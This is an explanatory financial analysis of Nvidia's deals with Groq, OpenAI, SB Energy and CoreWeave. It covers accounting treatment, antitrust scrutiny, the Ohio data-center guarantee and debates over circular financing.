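The cash-flow statement is weaker evidence. Nvidia listed the $13 billion on its own line, labelled "Groq, Inc.", separate from the $1.5 billion under "Acquisitions, net of cash acquired". It may have done this because the payment was so large, or because it did not want to call the deal an acquisition. Nvidia listed the later $2.9 billion under financing, as if it were repaying a debt to the seller. That would be normal whether it had bought a business or only assets.

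This treatment also helps Nvidia's reported profit. Nvidia is writing off the technology over five years, at $500 million a year, but it writes down goodwill only if its value falls. If Nvidia had spread the full $16.9 billion over five years, the cost would have been about $3.4 billion a year. If it divides the Poolside fee in the same proportions, it will write off only about $900 million of the $6 billion, at roughly $45 million a quarter.

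Nvidia told Intelligibberish's *Senators Probe NVIDIA's $20B Groq Deal for Antitrust Evasion* (2026) or another outlet it quoted that it "did not acquire Groq".

That is true of the company itself, since Nvidia bought no shares, customer contracts or existing products. But Nvidia's own accounts imply that it bought a business, so it is hard to call the deal an ordinary licence. The accounts don't settle whether the deal was a merger under antitrust law, which applies different tests.

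### The dispute over merger review

US law requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of large mergers before completing them, and either agency can sue to block a deal. A non-exclusive licence and a round of hiring normally require no such notice.

In February 2026, Democratic senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to both agencies that deals like Groq's "function as de facto mergers" and asked them to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law. They cited the data-labelling firm Scale AI, whose chief executive left for Meta in a similar deal in 2025, as a warning of what can happen to the company left behind. Scale laid off 200 employees within weeks, and Google, its largest customer, cut ties because it saw Scale as part of a competitor.

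Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia in March that it had acquired Groq "in all but name". They argued that Nvidia already controlled about 90% of the market for high-end data-center GPUs, and that the market for inference chips was more competitive, with Groq a growing threat. Other companies can still license Groq's technology, but the senators said it would be worth less to them now that the people who would have improved it work for Nvidia. This is their best argument, and it is supported by Nvidia's accounts, in which the company assigned most of the price to the workforce and future development. The senators overstated the deal when they repeated a press report that Nvidia would get "all of Groq's assets", since Nvidia did not take the customer contracts or existing products.

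The senators' legal argument depends partly on Nvidia's motive. Under a federal regulation, the agencies must disregard any device companies use to avoid their notification duties, and judge a deal by its substance. The senators therefore asked Nvidia why it hadn't bought Groq outright, and whether it wanted to avoid antitrust scrutiny.

Nvidia may also have avoided buying all of Groq because that would have brought it a cloud service that competes with some of its own customers. The structure may also save tax, because Nvidia can deduct the goodwill, which a buyer of a company's shares usually cannot do. At the 21% federal rate, deducting $14.4 billion would eventually save about $3 billion. Avoiding a merger review was still valuable in itself, because a contested review can take many months, and Nvidia had paid the first $13 billion by January 25, about a month after the announcement.

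FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson announced in January 2026 that the agency would investigate deals of this kind. The FTC had already looked into Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection AI and Amazon's with Adept, and the Justice Department had been examining Google's deal with Character.AI.

The Justice Department also opened an investigation into the Groq deal shortly after the December announcement and sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). An Nvidia spokesperson replied that Groq's story showed the American system rewarding entrepreneurs and benefiting consumers. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* pointed out that this reply defends the deal's result but doesn't address whether Nvidia chose its structure to avoid scrutiny.

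The Next Web expected the case to be hard to prove, because the test in antitrust law is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. It reported that the department could seek fines but was unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. The investigation was still open in September 2026.

The Next Web also suggested that the Poolside deal could help the investigators by making the Groq deal look like part of a pattern. The competition case against the Poolside deal would be weaker, though, because Poolside was a customer for Nvidia's chips and only a small competitor to its Nemotron models, while Groq challenged the business that earns Nvidia most of its money.

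## Nvidia's stake in OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. The plan openly tied Nvidia's investment to its own sales, and it made circular financing, until then a niche worry, widely debated. The companies never made the plan binding, and in early 2026 they replaced it with Nvidia's purchase of about $30 billion of OpenAI shares, which reportedly did not depend on how many chips OpenAI installed.

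### How the letter of intent linked money to chips

Nvidia acquired a small stake in OpenAI by joining its $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. On September 22, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the two companies had signed a letter of intent, which does not oblige either side to complete the planned deal. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, containing millions of GPUs, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed". Data-center companies measure their sites by electrical power, and 10 gigawatts would meet the needs of more than 8 million US households, according to RTÉ's *Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI*.

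A person close to OpenAI, whom RTÉ did not name, described two separate but intertwined transactions, one for shares and one for chips. Combined with the announcement, this account gives the following sequence:

1. OpenAI and Nvidia sign a final agreement for OpenAI to purchase Nvidia systems.
2. Nvidia pays the first $10 billion and receives non-voting shares. Investors had most recently valued OpenAI at $500 billion, so this would buy about 2% of the company.
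3. OpenAI and its partners prepare a site with enough power, and Nvidia delivers the first gigawatt of systems in the second half of 2026, using its Vera Rubin generation of chips.
4. As OpenAI puts more gigawatts into service, Nvidia buys more shares, up to a total of $100 billion.

If Nvidia split the money evenly, it would invest $10 billion per gigawatt. Because it would pay the first $10 billion before delivering any chips, OpenAI could spend that money on the first gigawatt and put each later instalment towards the next gigawatt.

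OpenAI would still have had to find most of the money elsewhere. NewStreet Research estimated that every $10 billion Nvidia invested would bring it $35 billion in GPU purchases or lease payments, Kahn reported. At that rate, the full $100 billion would have brought Nvidia $350 billion, over one and a half times its revenue for the year to January 2026. Nvidia's investment could have covered at most 29% of that, so OpenAI would have needed another $25 billion for chips for each gigawatt, plus the cost of buildings and power.

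On these numbers, the plan was very attractive for Nvidia. At a gross margin of 75%, chips that sell for $35 billion cost about $8.75 billion to make. After paying $10 billion for shares, Nvidia would finish each stage with about $16 billion more cash, as well as the shares. If Nvidia leased the chips instead, it would first spend nearly $19 billion on shares and production, then wait years for the rent.

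The instalments also gave OpenAI a reason to stay with Nvidia, because it would have received no money from Nvidia for a gigawatt of its own chips. OpenAI was designing its own chip with Broadcom and the manufacturer TSMC, and a person familiar with the matter told reporters that the deal did not change this.

### Why this plan started a wider debate

Nvidia had invested in customers for years. It put about $1 billion into AI startups in 2024, according to figures from Dealroom and the Financial Times that Kahn cited. The OpenAI plan was for up to a hundred times that amount, and Nvidia and OpenAI presented the investment and the chips as parts of one project.

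Nvidia also depended heavily on OpenAI. In a statement published with Nvidia's results in August 2026, Jensen Huang recalled that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout". He did not name the lab, but it was almost certainly OpenAI. If OpenAI needed Nvidia's help to pay for its data centers, investors had reason to ask how secure Nvidia's own growth was.

Nvidia's shares rose by as much as 4.4% to a record after the announcement, and shares in Oracle, which builds data centers for OpenAI, gained about 6%. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, expected the deal to fuel existing concerns about circularity, but also thought it would help OpenAI meet its "very aspirational goals" and help Nvidia make sure the data centers got built. That help with the data centers could also be an argument against the deal, because if OpenAI could not have built them without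 Nvidia's money, some of Nvidia's future sales would exist only because Nvidia had paid for them.

Seaport analyst Jay Goldberg called such deals emblematic of "bubble-like behavior". Kahn compared them to telecom vendor financing before the 2001 crash, but thought customer financing accounted for a fairly small share of Nvidia's revenue at the time. The objection was therefore mostly about the revenue Nvidia would report in later years.

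Andre Barlow, an antitrust lawyer, thought the deal could combine Nvidia's dominance in chips with OpenAI's lead in software, making it harder for rival chipmakers such as AMD, and for OpenAI's competitors, to grow. AMD soon made its own deal to support OpenAI's chip purchases.

### Would OpenAI have spent the money on Nvidia chips?

In response to the criticism, Nvidia told Bernstein that OpenAI would not use the investment to buy Nvidia products directly. This fits the companies' announcement that the money would support the deployment "including datacenter and power capacity". It fits less well with the claim by the person close to OpenAI that OpenAI could use the cash to buy Nvidia's chips. The companies never signed a final contract that would have settled the matter.

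Even a binding promise not to spend Nvidia's money on its chips would have achieved little, because money is interchangeable. Suppose a gigawatt costs $35 billion for chips and $15 billion (an invented figure) for the building and power. Whether OpenAI spends Nvidia's $10 billion on chips or on the building, it still needs $40 billion from other sources, and Nvidia still sells $35 billion of chips. The restriction would matter only if it made OpenAI spend more on buildings and power than it had planned.

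The word "direct" also excludes much of OpenAI's computing, which it rents from CoreWeave and other cloud companies. All of Nvidia's money could come back as GPU orders from those companies without OpenAI buying any chips directly. Nvidia owned about 7% of CoreWeave in mid-2025, so it had invested in both the cloud company and its customer. Leasing chips from Nvidia would not strictly be a purchase either.

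In its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to April 26, Nvidia estimated that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. It did not name the company, but Nvidia (2025) had used the same phrase to describe OpenAI at the end of its version of the September announcement. Nvidia repeated the estimate in its next quarterly report.

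Nvidia has been similarly open about its investments in general. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in its annual report for the year to January 2026, lists investments in AI developers "that purchase our products directly or through CSPs" (cloud service providers). So the reply to Bernstein may have been accurate, but it did not answer the concern.

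A better defense of Nvidia is that OpenAI would have bought the chips anyway. OpenAI had more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025 and could attract other investors. In early 2026 it set out to raise more than $100 billion, with Nvidia providing less than a third. If other investors would have taken Nvidia's place, Nvidia's money affected who owned OpenAI but not how many chips it used. Nvidia's revenue also more than doubled in the year to the July 2026 quarter, even though its $100 billion investment plan never took effect.

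This defense is plausible but incomplete. Nvidia's backing also lowered OpenAI's borrowing costs, according to Kahn, so Nvidia could increase OpenAI's spending by more than it invested, even if other investors were willing to buy the same shares. Nvidia's revenue growth also does not show what its sales would have been without customer funding, because Nvidia was investing in many other AI companies at the same time.

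### From $100 billion to about $30 billion

The companies expected to agree on the details "in the coming weeks", but two months later they still had not. In its quarterly report of November 19, 2025, Nvidia warned that there was "no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements" with OpenAI (Newsio, 2025). In the notes, Nvidia described the letter of intent as "an opportunity to invest in OpenAI". It put its total investment commitments at $6.5 billion, including $5 billion for the chipmaker Intel, so it had not included any of the $100 billion.

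Nvidia was more upbeat on its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that day, naming OpenAI among seven AI developers whose rising spending on computing it considered a source of growth. On December 2, its finance chief, Colette Kress, confirmed at an investor conference that the OpenAI deal was still only a letter of intent, according to Fortune (2025).

At the end of January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the negotiations had broken down after some people inside Nvidia raised concerns about the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026). Huang replied within a day that Nvidia would join OpenAI's latest funding round, in what might be "the largest investment we've ever made" (Bloomberg, *Nvidia CEO Says New OpenAI Investment May Be Largest Yet*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Huang said of the $100 billion, "it was never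 a commitment", and that Nvidia would consider each round separately.

Huang was right about the legal position. At the end of the original press release, Nvidia had listed its intention to invest among the "forward-looking statements", which companies routinely warn may not come true. But the companies had put the $100 billion near the top of that release, and the press took it as a promise. On the day of the announcement, Lichtenberg (2025) described Nvidia as "pledging" the money. Nvidia later cautioned investors that companies' announcements of plans to buy its products are often non-binding and may not lead to firm orders.

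Mishra (2026), in *Nvidia Pivots To $30 Billion Direct Stake In OpenAI*, reported on February 19 that the new investment was in its final stages and would effectively replace the September plan. OpenAI was seeking more than $100 billion in total at a pre-money valuation of about $730 billion, according to *Nvidia Abandons Milestone-Linked Deal, Bets $30 Billion Directly on OpenAI Equity* (2026), which cited Reuters and CNBC. If OpenAI raised $100 billion, it would be worth about $830 billion, and Nvidia's $30 billion would buy about 3.6% of it. The pre-money valuation was 46% higher than OpenAI's $500 billion valuation the previous September.

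Nvidia's accounts do not itemize its OpenAI investment, but they show that it cannot have paid the full $30 billion by April 26, 2026. It spent $18.6 billion on all its purchases of non-marketable securities in the quarter ending that day. Over the six months to July 26, it added $31.0 billion to its stakes in private companies, so it could have paid OpenAI in full by then only if it had invested almost nothing in other private companies.

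Nvidia is probably paying for its OpenAI stake in instalments. At the end of July it had promised another $25 billion to AI developers and other private companies, $18 billion of it due by January 2027, and some of this money may be for OpenAI. Nvidia says these commitments are subject to "certain contingencies", which it does not list. Some payments to OpenAI may therefore still carry conditions, although according to reports in February the investment was no longer linked to the deployment of chips.

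### What the share purchase changed

The table compares the two versions, using press reports for the terms that Nvidia has not itemized in its accounts.

| | Plan of September 2025 | Share purchase of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $100 billion | About $30 billion |
| Timing of payments | $10 billion after a purchase agreement, the rest as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt | Probably in instalments |
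| Linked to deploying Nvidia chips | Yes | Reportedly not |
| Valuation of OpenAI | $500 billion at the time of the announcement | About $730 billion before the new money |

The most important change is that OpenAI no longer has to install Nvidia systems to receive Nvidia's money. It can buy from AMD or use its own chips without losing the investment, so the payments look less like a rebate on chips. The share price is also easier to trust if other investors paid it in the same round. Under the staged plan, Nvidia might have accepted a high price for OpenAI's shares to secure the next chip order, which would have amounted to a hidden discount.

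Under the original plan, OpenAI might have come to rely on a new payment from Nvidia for every gigawatt it built. If Nvidia had then stopped investing, its own sales could have fallen. With a smaller, single investment, even one paid in instalments, OpenAI has to plan for other sources of money.

The new deal is riskier for Nvidia in one respect. Under the staged plan, Nvidia could have stopped paying if OpenAI had stopped building data centers. The new deal is not tied to deployment, so Nvidia may have to pay the full amount even if OpenAI's orders fall, though its maximum loss is $30 billion instead of $100 billion.

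The share purchase is still circular financing. OpenAI was expected to spend much of the new capital on AI infrastructure, including Nvidia's GPUs, according to BeInCrypto, which cited the Financial Times. Mishra reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped it would remain a "gigantic customer". By March 2026 OpenAI had also agreed to buy the 3 gigawatts of inference capacity that Warren and Blumenthal mentioned in their letter about Groq. At NewStreet's rate of $35 billion per gigawatt, that would be worth roughly $105 billion to Nvidia, three and a half times its investment, although inference systems may cost a different amount.

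The OpenAI investment could affect Nvidia's revenue far more than the Poolside deal, in which at most one day's worth of revenue could return to Nvidia. If OpenAI had received the full $30 billion from Nvidia and spent it all on Nvidia chips in the six months to July 2026, that spending would have made up about 17% of Nvidia's revenue for the period. The real share must be smaller, because Nvidia had probably not paid the full amount and OpenAI has many other costs.

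In August 2026, Nvidia again explicitly tied its financial support for OpenAI to its chips. It guaranteed part of OpenAI's rent and power payments at a planned data-center campus in Ohio that will house almost only Nvidia systems.

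## Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data center

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for a data center that OpenAI planned to rent in southern Ohio. Nvidia was also reportedly considering separately financing $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases. On August 17 Nvidia signed a smaller version of the guarantee, under which it may have to pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI defaults, about three and a half times its planned investment in OpenAI's shares.

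### The market's reaction in July

Nvidia's shares were down 4.5% by late morning on the day of the reports, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*. The company was worth about $5 trillion, so its value fell by roughly $225 billion, nearly as much as the guarantee. Nvidia would have to pay the full amount only if OpenAI failed and the site were almost worthless, so the likely cost of the guarantee cannot explain such a large fall. Investors may have taken the plan as a sign that OpenAI could not pay for its data centers alone, which would threaten Nvidia's future sales. Nvidia also announced an investment in another AI startup that day, so the Ohio reports may not account for the whole fall.

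Credit default swaps on Nvidia's bonds pay out if Nvidia defaults. Their price rose more that day than on any other since active trading began in November 2025, according to ICE Data Services figures that Bloomberg cited, though that covers only about eight months of trading. The price increase is easier to connect to the guarantee. Shareholders profit if the guarantee leads to more chip sales, but bondholders receive the same interest however many chips Nvidia sells, and a large guarantee makes it slightly more likely that Nvidia cannot repay them.

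### Who is building the site

SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, will build and operate the data centers on and around a former uranium-enrichment plant near Piketon, Ohio. It will lease them to OpenAI for 20 years, according to Nvidia (2026). OpenAI is to take 8 gigawatts, and Nvidia's guarantee covers the first 4.25. These figures include only the power that reaches the computers, so SB Energy and SoftBank plan to build at least 10 gigawatts of generation to supply the site. Most of that capacity will come from gas plants that Japan is funding under a 2025 trade deal with the US, according to US officials cited in Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026).

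Nvidia will also invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, the data center's developer. OpenAI and SoftBank had invested $1 billion in SB Energy a few months earlier (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, Reuters). Nvidia will therefore own shares in both SB Energy, the landlord, and OpenAI, the tenant, while guaranteeing OpenAI's payments to SB Energy.

### The terms of the guarantee

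In August, Nvidia published a template of the contract, a residual value guaranty, with its quarterly report, with many figures redacted. Nvidia signed several of these guaranties. Universal Asset Owners (2026), a newsletter for large investors, quoted a separate Nvidia filing that gives their cumulative cap as $105 billion.

Each guaranty takes effect when its lease begins. Nvidia doesn't have to cover a loss on a building until SB Energy has finished it and met the lease's conditions for being ready for service. SB Energy and its lenders therefore seem to bear most of the risk that construction runs late or over budget. The contract also defines a payment for ending a lease before that point, but the public version doesn't show who would owe it or when.

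Nvidia may have to pay if OpenAI becomes insolvent, or if OpenAI misses payments due under the lease and fails to catch up in the time allowed. In both cases the landlord must also have the right to end the lease and intend to do so, so one late payment is not enough. The landlord has to warn Nvidia first, and Nvidia may pay what OpenAI owes to keep the lease going.

If OpenAI's default does trigger the guaranty, Nvidia has some time to check the facts, during which it pays certain costs. It can then choose to:

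- take over the lease, or name another company to take it over
- have the landlord look for a new tenant
- have the landlord put the property up for sale
- let the lease end
- postpone the decision for up to a year, while paying certain costs.

If Nvidia takes over the lease, it pays rent on the site instead of compensating the landlord for a loss. This could be the cheapest option if demand for computing is still strong, because Nvidia would control a finished site with its own power supply.

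The size of any loss payment depends on a "guaranteed minimum value" for each building, which reflects the costs of the data center, its power and its transmission lines. Nvidia redacted the formula, but the contract defines the net proceeds of a sale, which suggests that Nvidia pays the difference if the property sells for less than the guaranteed value. The guarantee covers only some of the lease and power payments and does not cover OpenAI's chips.

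The landlord has to pursue OpenAI's parent company and any insurance claims while pursuing Nvidia. Whatever it collects from them reduces the maximum Nvidia can owe. OpenAI has also promised to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but that promise may be worth little, because Nvidia pays only if OpenAI is insolvent or has stopped paying. Nvidia warns investors that it may not recover the money "promptly or in full". Nvidia isn't liable for any change to the lease that it hasn't approved, which gives it some protection against the landlord and OpenAI making a deal at its expense.

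Each guaranty lasts up to 20 years, and the amount at risk falls as OpenAI pays its rent. The data centers should open in nine phases between 2028 and 2030, so the last guaranty could run until about 2050. Nvidia's exposure may never reach the full $105 billion, because the guaranties for the first phases will already have shrunk by the time the last phase opens.

A guaranty can also end early if OpenAI replaces it with a guarantee from a sufficiently strong bank, if OpenAI ends the lease in a way the lease permits, or once the landlord has received full payment for its loss. Nvidia redacted three other events that would end it early.

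The best-known condition for releasing Nvidia from the guarantee is that OpenAI earns a high enough credit rating, though Nvidia redacted the required rating. This reduces Nvidia's risk less than it might seem, because a company that earns a good rating is unlikely to default soon anyway. If OpenAI struggles, it won't get the rating and the guarantee will stay in place. The release would help Nvidia most if OpenAI earned the rating and then got into trouble years later.

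In return, the site must use only Nvidia's computing systems for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. Nvidia has not disclosed any fee for the guarantee, so exclusivity appears to be the main thing it gets in exchange. The public version of the contract doesn't show whether exclusivity would continue if the guarantee ended early because of OpenAI's credit rating.

### Why $250 billion became $105 billion

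The guarantee shrank in at least two steps. By August 14 the Wall Street Journal was reporting a figure of "less than $120 billion", and three days later Nvidia signed for $105 billion, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). Hong linked the cut to investors' worries about circular financing. That is plausible given the fall in Nvidia's shares, but neither Nvidia nor OpenAI has explained the change.

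Most of the $145 billion reduction may reflect a smaller project. If the $250 billion was for all 8 gigawatts, it came to about $31 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, a guarantee for 4.25 gigawatts would be about $133 billion, so the smaller size would account for $117 billion of the reduction. The other $28 billion would reflect a smaller guarantee per gigawatt, about $25 billion instead of $31 billion.

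The reported chip financing also suggests that the July talks were about the whole site. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, a blog post defending the deal, Nvidia estimated that filling 4.25 gigawatts once would bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At that rate, filling 8 gigawatts would bring in roughly $280 billion to $375 billion, a range that includes the $350 billion in the July reports. But the reports did not tie all of those chips to Ohio.

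Nvidia has an option to extend its guarantee to the remaining 3.75 gigawatts, which at $25 billion per gigawatt would take the total to nearly $200 billion. This lets Nvidia wait to see how OpenAI is doing before it takes on the second half of the risk.

### Cheaper debt for the developer

SB Energy has to borrow heavily long before it receives any rent. Its lenders expect to be repaid from OpenAI's rent over the following 20 years, so without a guarantee, the loan is about as risky as a loan to OpenAI. If OpenAI failed, lenders would be left with a specialized building and might not find another tenant willing to pay as much.

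With the guarantee, lenders lose money only if OpenAI defaults and Nvidia either cannot pay or owes too little to cover the loss. Nvidia is much less likely to default than OpenAI, so lenders can accept lower interest. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that this was the purpose of the plan. At the interest rates Kahn gave for startups and for companies like Microsoft, the saving could reach $600 million to $900 million a year per $10 billion of debt. The real saving is probably smaller, because the guarantee covers only part of the payments and the property itself would have given lenders some protection even without the guarantee.

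The guarantee makes the project cheaper, but it transfers part of the risk from the lenders to Nvidia and its bondholders rather than removing it. This is consistent with the jump in the price of Nvidia's credit default swaps.

### The risk that shares do not carry

The most Nvidia can lose on its OpenAI shares is what it paid for them, but the guarantee may force it to pay tens of billions of dollars in cash at a time it does not choose.

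If Nvidia has to pay, it will probably be at a bad time. OpenAI is most likely to default if demand for AI disappoints or investors stop funding it, and either would also hurt Nvidia's other customers. Nvidia could then face a large bill while its sales were falling and its stake in OpenAI was losing value. The same slump would make it harder to sell the Ohio site or find a new tenant, increasing the bill.

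### An example of the loss

Suppose that OpenAI stops paying and the site loses half its value. The example depends on these assumptions:

- All nine phases are open, and the guaranteed value is still at the $105 billion cap.
- The site was also worth $105 billion before the default.
- The landlord sells it for half of that, and Nvidia pays the difference between the guaranteed value and the sale price.
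- OpenAI and insurers contribute nothing.
- There are no selling costs, and Nvidia pays no rent or power bills during the sale.

The site sells for $52.5 billion, so Nvidia pays the other $52.5 billion, a little less than the $59.7 billion of net income it reported for the quarter to July 2026. Nvidia could afford the payment, but it would use up most of the $56.6 billion the company then held in cash and marketable debt securities. Nvidia would probably lose much of its roughly $30 billion OpenAI stake at the same time.

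The result changes a lot with the timing and the site's original value. The table gives some variations, and the site loses half its value in every row but the last.

| When OpenAI stops paying | Guaranteed value | Sale price | Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first of nine equal phases is open | $12 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| All phases are open, as above | $105 billion | $52.5 billion | $52.5 billion |
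| All phases are open, but the site was worth $130 billion | $105 billion | $65 billion | $40 billion |
| Rent payments have already halved the guaranteed value | $52.5 billion | $52.5 billion | Nothing |
| All phases are open, and nobody will buy the site | $105 billion | Nothing | $105 billion |

In the third row, the site loses $65 billion in value, and its owner and lenders bear $25 billion of that loss. The fourth row shows how much Nvidia gains if OpenAI pays rent for several years before getting into financial trouble.

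### The case for the guarantee

Nvidia presents the guarantee as a response to a shortage of sites with power, similar to the commitments it makes to suppliers to secure scarce parts. A site also lasts much longer than its chips, so OpenAI could replace its Nvidia systems several times over 20 years.

The possible profits are large enough to justify considerable risk. At a gross margin of 75%, sales of $150 billion to $200 billion would earn Nvidia about $113 billion to $150 billion of gross profit. If OpenAI bought and paid for one full set of chips before it defaulted, Nvidia could pay out the whole $105 billion and still have some gross profit left from the project. This comparison overstates the benefit of the guarantee because it counts every chip sold in Ohio, including some that Nvidia could have sold to other customers or to OpenAI at another site.

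With limited exceptions, the guarantee also keeps chips from Nvidia's competitors AMD and Broadcom out of the Ohio site, the largest single campus in OpenAI's plans, according to *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center*, an analysis by the technology research firm Futurum. OpenAI can still spend Nvidia's share investment on those companies' chips for use elsewhere.

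Nvidia can also probably withstand a default. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, said in DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) that the main providers' strong balance sheets and cash flows reduced near-term risks. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a technology strategist at the bank ING, saw no risk to the industry as a whole from the links between AI companies. Both spoke before the deal, when the reported guarantee was almost $250 billion, so their reasoning applies more strongly to $105 billion. But they based their confidence on the finances of companies like Nvidia during a boom, and the guarantees will last until about 2050.

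### The case against

Jensen Huang denied on X that the deal was circular financing, saying "OpenAI will pay the lease", Axios reported. He is right that Nvidia is not sending OpenAI money that comes straight back as chip revenue. But Nvidia's guarantee helps SB Energy borrow for a building that OpenAI will fill with Nvidia chips, so the deal fits the definition of circular financing even if OpenAI pays every bill on time.

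According to Hong, Nvidia told investors that each gigawatt would cost about $50 billion to $60 billion in total, and that OpenAI would have to reinvest future revenue to fund the work. The first 4.25 gigawatts would therefore cost roughly $210 billion to $255 billion. If OpenAI's revenue grows more slowly than expected, it will have to raise more money from investors, possibly including Nvidia, to pay the rent that Nvidia has guaranteed.

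Nvidia's plan for a default by OpenAI is also less certain than its blog post suggests. In the post, Nvidia wrote that it could resell the capacity to another qualified tenant because so many companies use its chips. But in the risk section of its quarterly report, it warned that "a replacement tenant or buyer may not be found on acceptable terms". If OpenAI fails because it loses customers to another AI developer, that competitor may well want the site, but if demand for AI in general has fallen, there may be few tenants for 4.25 gigawatts in rural Ohio.

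The strongest evidence that the guarantee affects demand is Nvidia's own warning, in the same report, that customers' trouble securing sites and finance could delay or reduce their use of its products and slow its revenue growth. If that is correct, some of the Ohio sales would come later, or not at all, without the guarantee. This weakens the defense that OpenAI would have bought the same chips anyway. It does not mean the demand is artificial, since OpenAI may have plenty of paying users and still be unable to sign a 20-year lease without help.

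Some of the sales Nvidia gains from the guarantee will come at its competitors' expense rather than add to total demand for AI chips. Without the guarantee, OpenAI might have found a smaller site and filled part of it with AMD or Broadcom chips.

### The chip-financing plan and the November filing

Nvidia has not announced a $350 billion deal to finance OpenAI's chip purchases and did not mention one in its August quarterly report. It could not have supplied that much from its own resources, since its total assets were $320 billion at the end of July.

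Nvidia may instead be leaving this kind of lending to others. In August, it announced plans for financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The platforms are meant to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. These firms would supply the money and decide which projects to fund. Nvidia might guarantee part of the residual value on some projects, so it could still carry some of the risk. The agreements were preliminary, and Nvidia did not name OpenAI as a borrower.

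A July decision by staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission could help such platforms. According to Hong, the staff concluded that certain data-center debt falls outside a rule requiring sponsors that package debt into securities for investors to keep part of the risk.

The Ohio contract would also fit a plan in which Nvidia leased some chips to OpenAI. It lets Nvidia enter the data centers to repossess and sell equipment it owns there, and the landlord gives up any claim to that equipment. Nvidia would need these rights if it leased systems to OpenAI, although its lawyers may have included them only as a precaution.

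In November, Nvidia reported that its guarantees had risen by $9.5 billion in a quarter to a maximum of $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The cap for Ohio was still $105 billion. The increase came from guarantees for other partners, which grew from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). This doesn't show that the Ohio guarantee is safe, because the first data center there is not due to open until 2028.

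## CoreWeave and other companies that rent out Nvidia chips

GPU cloud companies buy Nvidia's chips mostly with borrowed money, so a small investment from Nvidia can support chip orders several times as large. CoreWeave is the best-known case. Nvidia is its supplier, shareholder and customer, and has promised to rent computing power that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers.

Nvidia's sales to GPU clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises reached $47.5 billion in the quarter to October 2026, nearly three times the figure a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer. These sales made up 44% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, though Nvidia doesn't say how much came from GPU clouds.

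### How a GPU cloud company pays for its chips

A large order usually starts when a customer, such as Meta or OpenAI, agrees to rent computing for several years. The GPU cloud company typically sets up a subsidiary to hold the contract and the chips. The subsidiary borrows from banks and investment funds to buy Nvidia systems, using the contract and the chips as collateral. Once the systems are running, the customer's payments cover electricity, rent and loan payments before the parent company gets anything.

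Lenders rarely cover the whole cost, because they want shareholders' money to absorb the first losses. A chipmaker that buys shares in the company therefore supplies the scarcest part of the funding.

The parent company can also borrow without collateral. Lenders charge much higher interest on these loans because repayment depends on what the subsidiaries have left after paying their own debts.

AI chips lose value quickly, so the loans have to be repaid within a few years. If the customer's contract lasts as long as the loan, the rental company doesn't need to worry much about what the chips will be worth afterwards. If the contract ends sooner, the company has to find another customer for old chips while it still owes money on them.

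### Nvidia's ties to CoreWeave

Nvidia invested $100 million in CoreWeave in 2023, according to the technology site techdatorom (2026). That August, CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion, 23 times Nvidia's investment, using its Nvidia chips as collateral. Other shareholders had also invested, so Nvidia's money was not the only equity supporting the loan.

Nvidia also became a CoreWeave customer in April 2023, when it agreed to buy cloud services from the company. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed a new $6.3 billion order under that agreement. The order, which runs until April 2032, requires Nvidia to buy any capacity that CoreWeave's other customers do not use, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025).

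Nvidia told Bloomberg that the agreement guarantees computing capacity will be in place when needed. But the agreement makes more sense as a way to help CoreWeave build before it has found customers than as a way for Nvidia to secure computing for itself, because Nvidia gets only the capacity nobody else wants, and gets least when computing is scarce. CoreWeave can order chips knowing that someone will pay for them, and Nvidia sells them sooner.

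Spread evenly, the order comes to a little under $1 billion a year, or about 7% of the revenue CoreWeave expects in 2026. When the companies signed it, CoreWeave's backlog, meaning revenue that customers have contracted to pay in future, was about $30.1 billion, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Deal Gives CoreWeave a $6.3 Billion Utilization Backstop Through 2032*. The order equaled about a fifth of that. By September 2026 the backlog was $132.5 billion, and the $6.3 billion order equaled less than a twentieth of it.

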